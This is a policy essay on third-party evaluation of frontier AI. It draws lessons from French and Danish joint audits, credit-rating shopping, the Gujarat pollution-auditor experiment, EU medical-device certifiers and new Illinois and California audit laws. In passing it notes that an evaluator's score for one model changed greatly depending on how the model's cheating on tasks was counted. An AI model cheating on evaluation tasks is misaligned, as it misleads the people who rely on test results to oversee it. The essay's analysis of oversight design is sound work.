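Accounts that auditors have approved rarely turn out to be false, so counting the ones that do can't reliably show whether a second auditor helps. If one company in 200 published seriously false accounts each year, a study of 120 companies over five years would find about three cases. If a second auditor prevented half of them, the study would find one or two, and the difference could easily be luck.

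Most researchers therefore use *abnormal accruals*. Accruals are the gap between profit and cash. If a company delivers €10 million of goods in December and the customer pays in March, the sale counts towards this year's profit, but the cash arrives next year. Managers can inflate accruals by recording sales too early or by ignoring debts that customers will never pay. Researchers estimate a company's normal accruals, for example from its sales growth, and call the remainder abnormal. A large remainder suggests that managers manipulated the figures and the auditor allowed it.

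Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues warn that these models have limited power to detect manipulation. A company can have unusual accruals for honest reasons, and a company with scrupulous managers will have small ones even if its auditor is careless. The measure can also miss fraud. If a company invents both a sale and the payment for it, with a forged bank letter like the one in the Parmalat case, profit and cash agree and the accruals look normal.

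Researchers use audit fees to estimate cost and effort because audit firms don't publish their hours. But auditors sometimes do additional work without charging for it, and a higher fee may only compensate a firm for the risk of paying for the other firm's mistakes.

### Studies of France and Sweden

Every French company that prepares group accounts has two auditors, so researchers can't compare joint audits with single audits within France. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) instead compared different pairs of auditors, using 467 listed companies in 2003. Companies with one auditor from the Big 4 (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had smaller profit-increasing abnormal accruals than companies with none, and companies with two Big 4 auditors had the smallest.

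This evidence is about which auditors to choose, and doesn't show whether two are better than one. It is uncertain even about the choice of auditors, because companies with many outside shareholders were more likely to hire Big 4 firms, and those shareholders may have kept the managers honest regardless of the auditor.

A later French study, Lobo, Paugam, Zhang and Casta (2017), reached the opposite conclusion about auditor pairs. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, it examined *goodwill*, roughly the premium a company paid for a business above the value of its assets. When the business does badly, the buyer should write the goodwill down, but managers dislike doing so. Companies with one Big 4 auditor and one smaller firm were more likely than those with two Big 4 auditors to write goodwill down when conditions called for it, and they explained the write-downs better.

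One possible explanation is that two Big 4 firms have similar methods and reputations, so they rely on each other more. That would fit the argument for pairing AI evaluators that use different methods. But I wouldn't put much weight on this explanation while a different measure of quality favours the opposite pairing.

The best result for joint audits comes from Sweden. *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* (Zerni, Haapamäki, Järvinen and Niemi, 2012) used data on Swedish companies from 2001 to 2007, including 1,257 annual observations of listed ones. Compared with companies that had a single auditor, those that voluntarily hired two had lower abnormal accruals and better credit ratings, and looked less likely to become insolvent. They were also more cautious about recording good news than bad news, and they paid higher audit fees.

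These companies chose to have two auditors, though. A company with sound accounts may hire a second firm to show that they are sound, in which case the second auditor isn't the reason the accounts are good. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues cite related work in which companies with strong minority shareholders were more likely to have joint auditors. Swedish law lets a large enough minority ask a public authority to appoint a second auditor. Such shareholders probably watch the managers closely in other ways too.

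The same question arises when an AI developer chooses to use a second evaluator. If its models later cause fewer incidents than a competitor's, the second evaluator may be the reason, or the developer may already have been more careful.

### Denmark before and after 2005

A simple comparison of France and Britain can't separate the effects of joint audits from those of the many other differences between the two countries. French auditors have six-year terms, for example, and France has restricted the other services they can sell to a company they audit.

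Denmark allows a better comparison because it ended its two-auditor requirement while much else stayed the same. Researchers can follow the same companies before and after the change, and the companies didn't choose when it happened. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied listed non-financial Danish companies from 2002 to 2010 and found no significant association between joint audits and abnormal accruals. Companies with two auditors paid around 10–25% more for audits than companies with one, although the difference faded after three years.

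Holm and Thinggaard (2018) also found no difference in abnormal accruals between Danish companies with one big auditor and those with joint auditors. Most of the finance directors they asked thought a single Big 4 firm did work of the same quality as joint auditors. Finance directors are not impartial judges of this, since auditors are there partly to detect their misreporting.

The Danish evidence is not experimental. Companies could choose whether to keep two auditors once the requirement ended, so those that did may have been unusual. Listed companies across the EU also had to adopt international accounting standards in 2005, which changed how Danish companies calculated their profits around the time the requirement ended and made the effects of the two changes hard to separate. Denmark also had few listed companies, so studies could have missed a modest benefit from a second auditor.

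If the second firm in Denmark often did less than a fifth of the work, abolishing the two-auditor requirement should have made little difference. The Danish results are good evidence that a weakly enforced requirement achieved little. They are less informative about the French system, and still less about two evaluators who each do a complete test.

The estimates of cost vary with the comparison, as one would expect if differences between countries distort them.

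| Comparison | Additional cost of a joint audit |
|---|---|
| French companies with Italian and British ones, 2007–2011 | About 40% |
| French companies with British ones, 2017 | 10–28%, except for the largest companies |
| Danish companies during and after the requirement, 2002–2010 | 10–25%, fading after three years |
| Danish companies with two auditors and with one big auditor, 2005–2008 | No general difference |

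The second row comes from *Joint Audit*, by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), and the others come from studies that Dijkgraaf and colleagues summarise. Even the highest figure is far below the 100% that a complete second audit might cost. Companies bought a division of labour with some review, and perhaps the price roughly matched the service they received.

### What the reviews and newer studies add

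In 2013, Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found limited support for the idea that joint audits improve quality, and some support for the idea that they cost more. Dijkgraaf and colleagues, who had more studies to review, reached much the same view in 2021. Apart from the Swedish study, they found only one with a positive effect, and it covered just 32 Egyptian companies.

In the most relevant of the newer studies, an experiment by Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander (2019), senior auditors and partners at a Big 4 firm in the Netherlands judged whether a company could stay in business. Some expected a review by a colleague, some worked under joint-audit conditions, and others expected no review. Those who expected a review by a colleague were significantly more sceptical than both other groups, and those under joint-audit conditions were the least sceptical.

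Hoos and colleagues suggest that auditors in a joint audit feel less accountable because two firms share the consequences. This resembles the loafing in the chemical-plant experiments, but these participants were professionals doing a task close to their real job. Their judgements were still hypothetical, and greater scepticism doesn't always make judgements more accurate.

Another study casts doubt on the French rule about balance. Haak, Muraz and Zieseniß (2018) looked at Danish joint audits from 2009 to 2012 and found higher abnormal accruals where the two firms shared the work more evenly. They suggest free-riding or poor coordination as explanations. But about 95% of the companies studied by Lesage and colleagues had switched to a single auditor by the end of 2010, so the remaining joint audits were a small and probably unusual group.

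Researchers may soon know more, because Denmark is no longer the only country to have abolished a joint-audit requirement. *Abolition of mandated joint‐audit requirements* (2022) examines a second case, in an emerging market. It measures how long auditors took to report, which matters to investors but doesn't show whether the reports were right.

French officials can point to particular cases in reply. In the early 2000s, Arthur Andersen stayed silent about how the media company Vivendi Universal had accounted for a deal involving the broadcaster BSkyB. The second auditor, the smaller firm Salustro Reydel, disclosed the irregularity with the support of the financial market authorities. A second auditor is meant to catch cases like this, even though one case would barely change an average of abnormal accruals.

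H3C also says that no major listed French company has gone bankrupt because of fraud. This is harder to interpret because such bankruptcies are rare everywhere, and six-year terms could have helped prevent them by making it difficult to dismiss an auditor who objects. H3C has defended the system for years but told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that it had never empirically evaluated the system's effect on quality.

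### The British proposals

Britain considered joint audits after the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) recommended them for most of the largest listed companies. At least one of the two audit firms would have to come from outside the Big 4.

The main purpose of joint audits was to create more large audit firms. Tyrie (2019), the authority's chair, wrote in *Letter from Andrew Tyrie to Greg Clark* that joint audits would increase the capacity of "challenger firms", which would give companies more choice and so improve quality. Another firm would also be able to take over the clients of a Big 4 firm if it failed.

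France gives this argument some support. Joint audits appear to have helped the French firm Mazars survive as a serious competitor. But in 2018 the Big 4 and Mazars together still earned 88% of the fees from listed companies, banks and insurers. In Denmark, the Big 4's share of audits rose after the country stopped requiring joint audits, because most companies that kept only one auditor chose a Big 4 firm.

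Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, opposed the recommendation. It saw no clear evidence that the French system had improved quality and noted that other countries had moved away from joint audits. Many companies worried about cost and complexity. Donald Brydon, who led a separate government review of auditing in 2019, also doubted that joint audits would improve quality.

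In 2021 the UK government instead proposed a *managed shared audit*, under which large companies would have to give a challenger firm "a meaningful portion" of their audit (UK government, *Business Secretary launches major overhaul of UK's audit regime*). A company could comply by hiring a challenger either as its only group auditor or to audit enough of its subsidiaries (Simmons & Simmons, *More PIEs in the ARGA*). In a shared audit, a lead firm would sign the group opinion alone, as in an ordinary group audit.

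The government preferred shared audits because a challenger would be liable only for its own part. A small firm that signs a joint opinion on a huge bank might have to pay for mistakes in work it could never have done itself. Shared audits should also cost less because they duplicate less work.

Mazars' *Restoring trust in audit and governance* called shared audit a weaker measure than joint audit, though a possible first step. Mazars stood to win clients from either, but its criticism was reasonable. A firm that audits only some subsidiaries learns less about the whole group than one that must sign the group opinion, and it has less standing to challenge the lead auditor. A shared audit would therefore not give outsiders a second opinion on the whole company.

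The government kept the plan in 2022 and intended to phase it in, but it never became law. In January 2026, the responsible minister, McDougall, told a parliamentary committee that the government would not consult on the wider package of audit reforms (McDougall, 2026, *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*). McDougall said that some of the reforms would increase costs for business, that audits had improved since Carillion, and that parliamentary time was short. By then, any idea of managed shared audit had "long since faded from discussion" (Hinks, *Government reneges on audit reform*).

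### Two ratings for structured finance in the EU

The EU has a rule that looks more like parallel evaluation. To create a *structured finance* product, a firm pools loans, such as mortgages, and sells investors claims on the repayments. Credit rating agencies judge how likely investors are to be paid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest rating to many of these products that later failed.

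Since 2013, EU law has required an issuer that wants such a product rated to hire at least two agencies to rate it independently. The agencies can't belong to the same group or hold shares in one another. Lawmakers wanted to make investors less dependent on a single agency's opinion and to open the market to more agencies. An issuer must also consider hiring an agency with no more than 10% of the market, and must record its decision if it doesn't hire one.

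Each agency separately rates the whole product, so investors can see disagreements that a joint opinion might hide. But the issuer still chooses and pays both agencies and supplies much of the data. If the issuer misstates the borrowers' incomes, both ratings can be wrong for the same reason.

The rule's effect is hard to isolate. By 2011 the European Central Bank already required two ratings for such products when banks offered them as security for loans, so many issuers had a strong reason to get a second rating anyway. The rule also covers the whole EU market at once, so no comparable group of European products falls outside it.

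The choice of which rating counts also matters. The central bank's rule used the second-best rating. When a product had only two ratings, that was the lower one, so either agency could make the product unacceptable. If the issuer added a third rating, two good ones were enough, and a single critical agency could no longer block the product. An AI developer could do the same by commissioning a third evaluator after one of the first two objects.

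### What could carry over to AI evaluation

The history of sham joint audits probably applies best to frontier AI, since it depends little on accounting. If a law or contract requires two evaluators, a developer can give one of them most of the access and let the other attend a few meetings. Publishing each evaluator's working days, model access and list of tests would make it easy to spot an evaluator who did little of the work. A fixed split of the work, such as 60/40, seems less useful, because a biology test may take less time than a review of a training run.

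The French six-year term is also worth adapting for AI evaluators. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, and a developer can't easily drop one that has a contract for several years. If the two evaluators' contracts end in different years, one team always knows the company well enough to brief the new one.

The disappointing results on audit quality are harder to apply to AI. Auditors have similar training and follow detailed standards, so a second firm will often do what the first would have done. AI evaluators have no settled standard, and METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much results can differ between reasonable methods. A second evaluator therefore has more opportunity than a second auditor to find something new, but less chance of settling a disagreement, because no agreed standard specifies how much effort the two evaluators should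 put into drawing out a model's abilities.

Abnormal accruals also differ from what AI evaluators look for. They mostly reflect modest exaggeration across many companies, while the most important failure in AI may be a single model with a dangerous ability. Even if we were sure that joint audits leave average accruals unchanged, we would know little about how often a second evaluator catches a rare but dangerous failure.

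Big 4 firms already have partners from outside the audit team check important judgements, and several companies told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that this was enough. The Danish studies therefore compare two firms with one that already reviews its own work. A six-person AI evaluator may have nobody to spare for such a review, so an outside second opinion could add more than it does in accounting. But the experiment by Hoos and colleagues suggests trying a cheaper remedy first, which is to have a colleague who took no part in the evaluation challenge its conclusions before publication.

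Requiring two evaluators could backfire because evaluators are scarce. Guo, Koch and Zhu (2017) modelled what would happen if a country with single audits introduced joint ones. In their model, smaller firms gained less when the law also required an equal split of the work, because large companies didn't trust them with half of it and chose two Big 4 firms. AI developers might likewise send all their work to the same two or three established evaluators, which would then have less time for each model. A smaller role for newcomers, as in the British plan, would give them experience, but testing a small part of a model under someone else's direction should not count as a second opinion on the whole model.

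## What a market of many evaluators does to quality

More evaluators could take on some of the work now done by the two or three best-known ones, but they would also give developers more verdicts to choose from. An evaluator that can lose work to a more lenient competitor has a reason to become more lenient too.

### Who evaluates frontier models, and who pays

The field grew quickly in 2026 from a small base. METR's *Updates* (2026) reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024 and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability lab at the University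 of Pennsylvania, still considers the field "not robust enough right now".

A shortage of qualified people may limit audits more than a shortage of money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit costs $300,000–$600,000, so $71 million would pay for more than a hundred, although METR has other work to fund. But few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge that an audit needs, and *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that developers often lure them away with lucrative offers.

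METR takes no payment from AI companies, including for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic, however, pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Anthropic said in its announcement that it did so because the work was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

Donations can create ties to the industry too. Miles Brundage founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote audits of frontier developers, though it doesn't conduct audits itself. By its launch in January, it had raised $7.5 million, partly from an AI insurance company and from current and former employees of frontier developers. An evaluator with similar donors wouldn't depend on a developer's management for its income, but some of its donors might own shares in the company it was evaluating.

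The terms of access vary as much as the funding. Some evaluators can publish without a developer's approval and others can't. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks evaluators have to rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power". More evaluators could make this worse, because one that refuses to test a model in four days has little leverage if another will accept.

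### Many evaluators and fragmentation

A market can have many evaluators without being fragmented. Suppose ten evaluators test models for biological risk, and each gets at least 20 working days, examines the version the developer will release and reports its results in a common format. Outsiders could compare their reports, whichever evaluator a developer chose. But even a market with two evaluators is fragmented if one has four days with a model that refuses dangerous questions, the other has a month with a model that doesn't, and neither may publish its testing conditions.

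One argument for having many evaluators is that they bring different methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of frontier developers, expects outside assessments to add "robust methodological independence" as well as expertise. A developer that can choose from ten evaluators is more likely to find two whose mistakes are largely unrelated.

Another argument for having many evaluators is capacity. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that evaluation has to be continuous and repeated, because the same model can give different answers to the same question and updates can change its behaviour. No single organisation of METR's size could do this for the whole industry. Between March and early November 2026, METR listed eight projects (reviews, model evaluations and tests of monitoring systems), six at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. It also ran a pilot with four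 developers, but the total is still small compared with the number of models that developers release and update.

A larger field of evaluators also keeps working when one of them fails. If an evaluator has its data stolen, loses its main donor, or falls out with a developer, another can take over. If there is only one qualified evaluator, a developer that wants outside testing has to accept that evaluator's weaknesses, and outsiders have nobody else to ask.

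A limited pool of experts can't staff an unlimited number of evaluators, though. Suppose 60 people can test for biological risk, and each evaluator needs three of them for management, contracts and security. With three evaluators, 51 people would be left for testing. With fifteen, only 15 would be left, or one per evaluator. Sharing administrative staff would help, but many tiny evaluators could still be worse at difficult tests than a few well-staffed ones.

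Evaluation results are already hard to compare. *Evaluation Cards* applied a common reporting scheme to 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found systematic gaps in what people report. Leaderboards, company blogs and research papers use incompatible formats and often leave out information needed to interpret a score. Confidential evaluations may have better documentation, but outsiders usually see less of it. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, told NPR that the sources of variation multiply as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to several interacting agents. Tests of how AI behaves in realistic conditions may therefore be the hardest to compare.

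### Publishing the best of several verdicts

Honest evaluators can still mislead the public if the developer decides which of their reports to publish. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled this for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, each agency gives an honest estimate that is right on average but contains random error. The company issuing the investment sees the ratings and publishes the most favourable one. Investors who don't allow for this selection will think the investment is safer than it is.

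The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose evaluators score a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at a score of 50 or above. The model's true score is 55. Each evaluator's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer publishes only the lowest score.

| Evaluators consulted | Chance that at least one score is below 50 | Average published score |
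|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 55 |
| 2 | 52% | 49 |
| 3 | 67% | 47 |
| 5 | 84% | 43 |
| 10 | 98% | 40 |

With five evaluators, a developer whose model is above the threshold can probably publish an honest report that puts it below, without pressuring or bribing anybody.

The gain from shopping depends on how noisy the evaluations are. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, five evaluators would give the developer a 3% chance of a score below 50. At 20 points, the chance would be 92%. Skreta and Veldkamp concluded that issuers have more reason to shop when an investment is complex, because the ratings then differ more. They expected competition between agencies to make the problem worse. AI evaluation looks complex in this sense. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the rule for counting cheating changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

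This creates a trade-off for parallel evaluation. Evaluators with different methods are less likely to share errors, but they give the developer a wider range of verdicts to choose from. In the example, if the correlation between the five evaluators' errors is 0.5, the average published score is 47 instead of 43. If their errors are identical, the developer gains nothing by asking more than one. So the case for publishing every report is strongest when the evaluators are most different.

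Readers can correct for much of the bias if they know how many evaluators the developer consulted. In this example, the lowest of five scores is about 12 points too low on average, so readers could add 12 points. The corrected score would have a standard error of 6.7 points, compared with 10 for a single evaluation and 4.5 for the average of all five. The deception therefore comes mostly from hiding the number of evaluations. This can easily happen even with a careful evaluator. In METR's pilot with four developers, companies could withdraw without public mention.

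A developer can also shop for a low score without paying for five full evaluations. It could ask evaluators about their methods first and hire the one whose tests usually produce the lowest scores. If it did this repeatedly, strict evaluators would lose work, and some might relax their standards to keep it. Skreta and Veldkamp assume honest agencies that never relax their standards in this way, but real agencies might.

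### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business for decades. A third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings from around a tenth in the late 1990s to about a third by 2007, partly through mergers. Because Fitch gained customers faster in some industries than in others, researchers could study the effect of competition.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied ratings of US companies, using Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry to measure competition there. Where Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default.

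The higher ratings in those industries predicted defaults less well than before. If the companies had simply become safer, the ratings should have predicted defaults just as well. Becker and Milbourn suggest that a rating agency has less to gain from a good reputation when competitors can take away its future profits.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because Fitch didn't enter industries at random. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang reexamined the question in 2015 and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for industry differences that could affect both. They think Fitch may have grown most where companies already had reasons to receive better ratings.

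Other newcomers appear to have had a better effect, perhaps because of who paid them. In a 2014 study, Han Xia compared S&P's ratings before and after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, started covering the same companies. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk once Egan-Jones arrived. Investors want early warning of a default, while a company that pays for its own rating wants a high one. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so something else could explain part of the improvement. Still, the result is what one would expect if the danger comes from evaluators competing for the favour of the companies they examine, rather than from competition in general.

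Competition can also push two agencies that rate the same product towards leniency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examined *collateralised debt obligations*, a complicated form of structured finance, from before the 2008 crisis. It found that products rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than products rated by only one. When one agency's model was more lenient, the other tended to adjust its rating upwards, beyond what its model supported. Two favourable ratings then made investors more confident without making the product safer. This is a serious warning about the EU's later rule requiring two ratings, which left the issuer to choose and pay both agencies. Evaluators A and B might likewise move towards the more favourable verdict if both know that the developer will compare them.

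### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to hire auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

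The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then made unannounced visits to some of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for fine particles in the air, but the repeat measurements suggested that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within a limit.

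The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest reductions at those that had polluted most. Few other studies of auditing can show that a change improved both the audits and what they are meant to protect.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, so better auditors don't explain the result. Using the same equipment, these auditors reported more truthfully on the factories the researchers had assigned to them than on those that had hired them, apparently because they had more incentive to be honest about the assigned ones.

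If auditors in Gujarat reported 7% of factories as over the limit and 59% really were, they caught at most 12% of the violators. A second auditor with the same success rate and independent errors would have raised this to about 22%. But a second auditor hired by the same factory would have had the same reason to report a reading just below the limit, so the real gain would probably have been much smaller. Changing who hired, paid and checked a single auditor had a far larger effect than adding a second one would have had.

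The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might achieve little if the auditor hoped to sell the factory other services later, and so might repeat measurements if the regulator ignored them. A government that copies only the cheapest part of the Gujarat system shouldn't expect the full effect.

AI evaluations are also harder to check than smoke readings. A particulate reading has a fairly clear right answer, and another engineer can repeat it within days. An evaluator can miss a dangerous ability through an honest mistake, and repeating its test requires the same model, tools and access. Unlike most of Gujarat's auditors, METR has a public reputation and depends on donors rather than the developers it evaluates. The incentive that distorted the readings in Gujarat exists wherever a developer chooses and pays its evaluator,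 though it would be too pessimistic to assume that AI evaluators lie as often.

### Europe's certifiers of medical devices

Europe relied on competing private certifiers for medical devices long before anyone proposed the same for AI. To sell a high-risk device such as a breast implant, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a *notified body*, usually a private organisation that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and a certificate from one EU country is valid in all of them.

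The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. By the time French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, surgeons had given PIP implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world.

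TÜV Rheinland hadn't tested the implants. The European Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies like it had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules. An AI evaluator that reads a developer's test results without testing the model can miss a deception in much the same way.

PIP deceived its certifier, but other certifiers may have been too lenient. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented artificial hip whose design resembled a model withdrawn for safety reasons, and found notified bodies willing to help it onto the market. The reporters were looking for lenient certifiers, so this doesn't show that most were lenient, but a manufacturer could find one the same way.

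The EU tightened the system after the PIP scandal. From 2013, joint teams from several countries and the European Commission assessed notified bodies, so no national authority judged its own certifiers alone. The Commission also recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years. Some notified bodies stopped certifying devices or had their approval restricted, and the total fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 by 2017. A law passed that year set stricter requirements and made unannounced visits compulsory, but only once every five years.

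The new law caused a shortage of notified bodies because they had to apply for approval again, and only about 20 had it when the law took effect in May 2021. They couldn't process every device in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and 2028 for others. AI has only a few dozen evaluators, and could face a worse shortage if strict approval came before new evaluators had time to grow.

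This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. The reforms covered all of Europe at once, and nobody can say how many faulty devices the old system would have approved in later years. The fall in the number of certifiers shows that the stricter checks affected the market, but not how much safer patients became.

### Which remedies fit the evidence

AEF-1, the voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, helps readers judge and compare reports. The public knows how little time SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model because SecureBio disclosed it under the standard. But AEF-1 gave SecureBio no power to fix the problem. SecureBio still tested the model, and OpenAI still released it. AEF-1 also doesn't change who chooses, pays or checks the evaluator. Gujarat's auditors already had official rules to follow, but their reports became much more truthful when the researchers changed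 who chose, paid and checked them.

A standard would guard better against evaluator shopping if it also required a public register of every evaluation that starts. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, asks evaluators to register their plans in advance and explain any departures from them. This makes it harder to run many tests and report only the best results. If the register also named the developer and model, outsiders could count the evaluations that never produced a public report. Evaluators could leave sensitive details of their methods out of the register.

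Government institutes are also trying to make evaluation results easier to compare. UK AISI announced that the international network of AI safety institutes had completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. Agreed reporting methods should help without requiring every evaluator to run the same test.

Accreditation would keep out evaluators who lack basic competence. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with levels of certification and endorsements for specialities, so that a good biology evaluator wouldn't automatically qualify to audit cybersecurity. Experience with medical devices suggests two precautions. Several accrediting bodies should check one another's decisions, since evaluators will otherwise apply to the most lenient one. Requirements should also become stricter gradually, because a test that most evaluators fail would leave many models without evaluation. Brundage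 and colleagues want the evaluation field to establish the programme. That makes sense while governments have few experts, but established evaluators would then help write the rules that decide who can compete with them.

An overseer could catch evaluators who qualify but then do poor work. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB in US accounting, with the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation. The repeat measurements in Gujarat served a similar purpose. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux provides some support from accounting. He compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused them. Auditors who could expect an inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients seemed to manipulate their profits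 less.

For AI, the overseer would sometimes have to repeat an evaluation rather than just read the file. Developers would have to keep the version of the model that was evaluated and give a second team access to it. Rechecking a random 10% of evaluations might be enough to change behaviour if the penalty for careless work were severe. If an evaluator saves $50,000 by skipping the difficult tests and has a 10% chance of being caught by a recheck, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 to make skipping them unprofitable. Losing its accreditation would easily cost a small evaluator more than that.

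The most direct remedy for shopping is to have someone other than the developer assign the evaluator. Evaluators would also no longer benefit from a reputation for leniency, because developers couldn't choose them for it. In 2010, the US Congress considered an assignment system for structured finance ratings but settled for asking the financial regulator to study it, and the regulator never introduced one.

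Random assignment would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, where any qualified auditor could measure a factory's smoke. Only a handful of organisations can test a model's knowledge of pathogens, and the one with the best methods may already know the developer well. An assigning body could draw at random from the qualified evaluators in each speciality, or let the developer choose one evaluator and assign the other itself. The second option would suit parallel evaluation because the developer could keep a good working relationship with an evaluator, and a large gap between the two reports would suggest that it had chosen a lenient one.

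Pooled funding would stop developers from rewarding favourable reports with more money. At the estimated price of a basic audit, two a year for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost about $3.6–7.2 million in total, a trivial sum for them. But money isn't enough, since even METR still needs the developers' goodwill. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor also has to worry about what an unfavourable report will do to its future business. Even if donors replaced the lost fees, a developer could still refuse access to its unreleased models unless the law required it.

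Evaluators paid from a pooled fund also need a right of access, and if evaluators are assigned, somebody needs to check their work. Gujarat had a version of all of these measures because its regulator could already require factories to admit an auditor. A market that adopts only a voluntary reporting standard has none of them.

### What Illinois and California require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor once a year.

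The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's main safety section, which includes following the developer's own published framework for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's embedded assessors don't have to answer that compliance question. The audit doesn't have to include new tests of the model, however. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the act lets the developer decide how much outside assessment to do.

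Under the act, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the results. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety, and must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Its report has to cover its methods and conflicts of interest, and a lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact parts for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. Failing to have an audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

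The developer chooses the auditor and pays it, as the factories did in Gujarat. The act doesn't require accreditation or give any public body the job of assigning auditors or repeating their work. Publication limits shopping for results, because a developer can't simply keep an unfavourable report private, but it can still pick an auditor with a reputation for leniency. The act also doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly count, while a partnership to sell the developer's products, like Accenture's with Anthropic, might not.

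California's two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. SB 813 covers *independent verification organisations*, auditors that a state agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising these organisations and procedures for suspending them. They must be independent of the companies they assess, but those companies may pay them reasonable market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

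SB 813 gives developers a reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the recognised standards will count as relevant evidence, though it won't settle the case. That could encourage good audits, but it could also encourage a developer to commission several and present only the best one in court, since the law doesn't require it to publish them all.

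AB 1405 is closer to a licence, though a weak one. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must create a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Applicants describe their methods and pay a fee, and the agency can remove auditors for violations. Registration doesn't test competence, and the register must state that being listed isn't an endorsement by the state.

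AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than Illinois does. An auditor can't examine its own work, so a company in Goodfire's position couldn't audit training controls that it substantially helped develop. Nobody may audit a part of a company that they had significant responsibility for in the previous 12 months, or negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence. That would expose some of the gaps that split mandates leave, but the auditor only has to give the report to its client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

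| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
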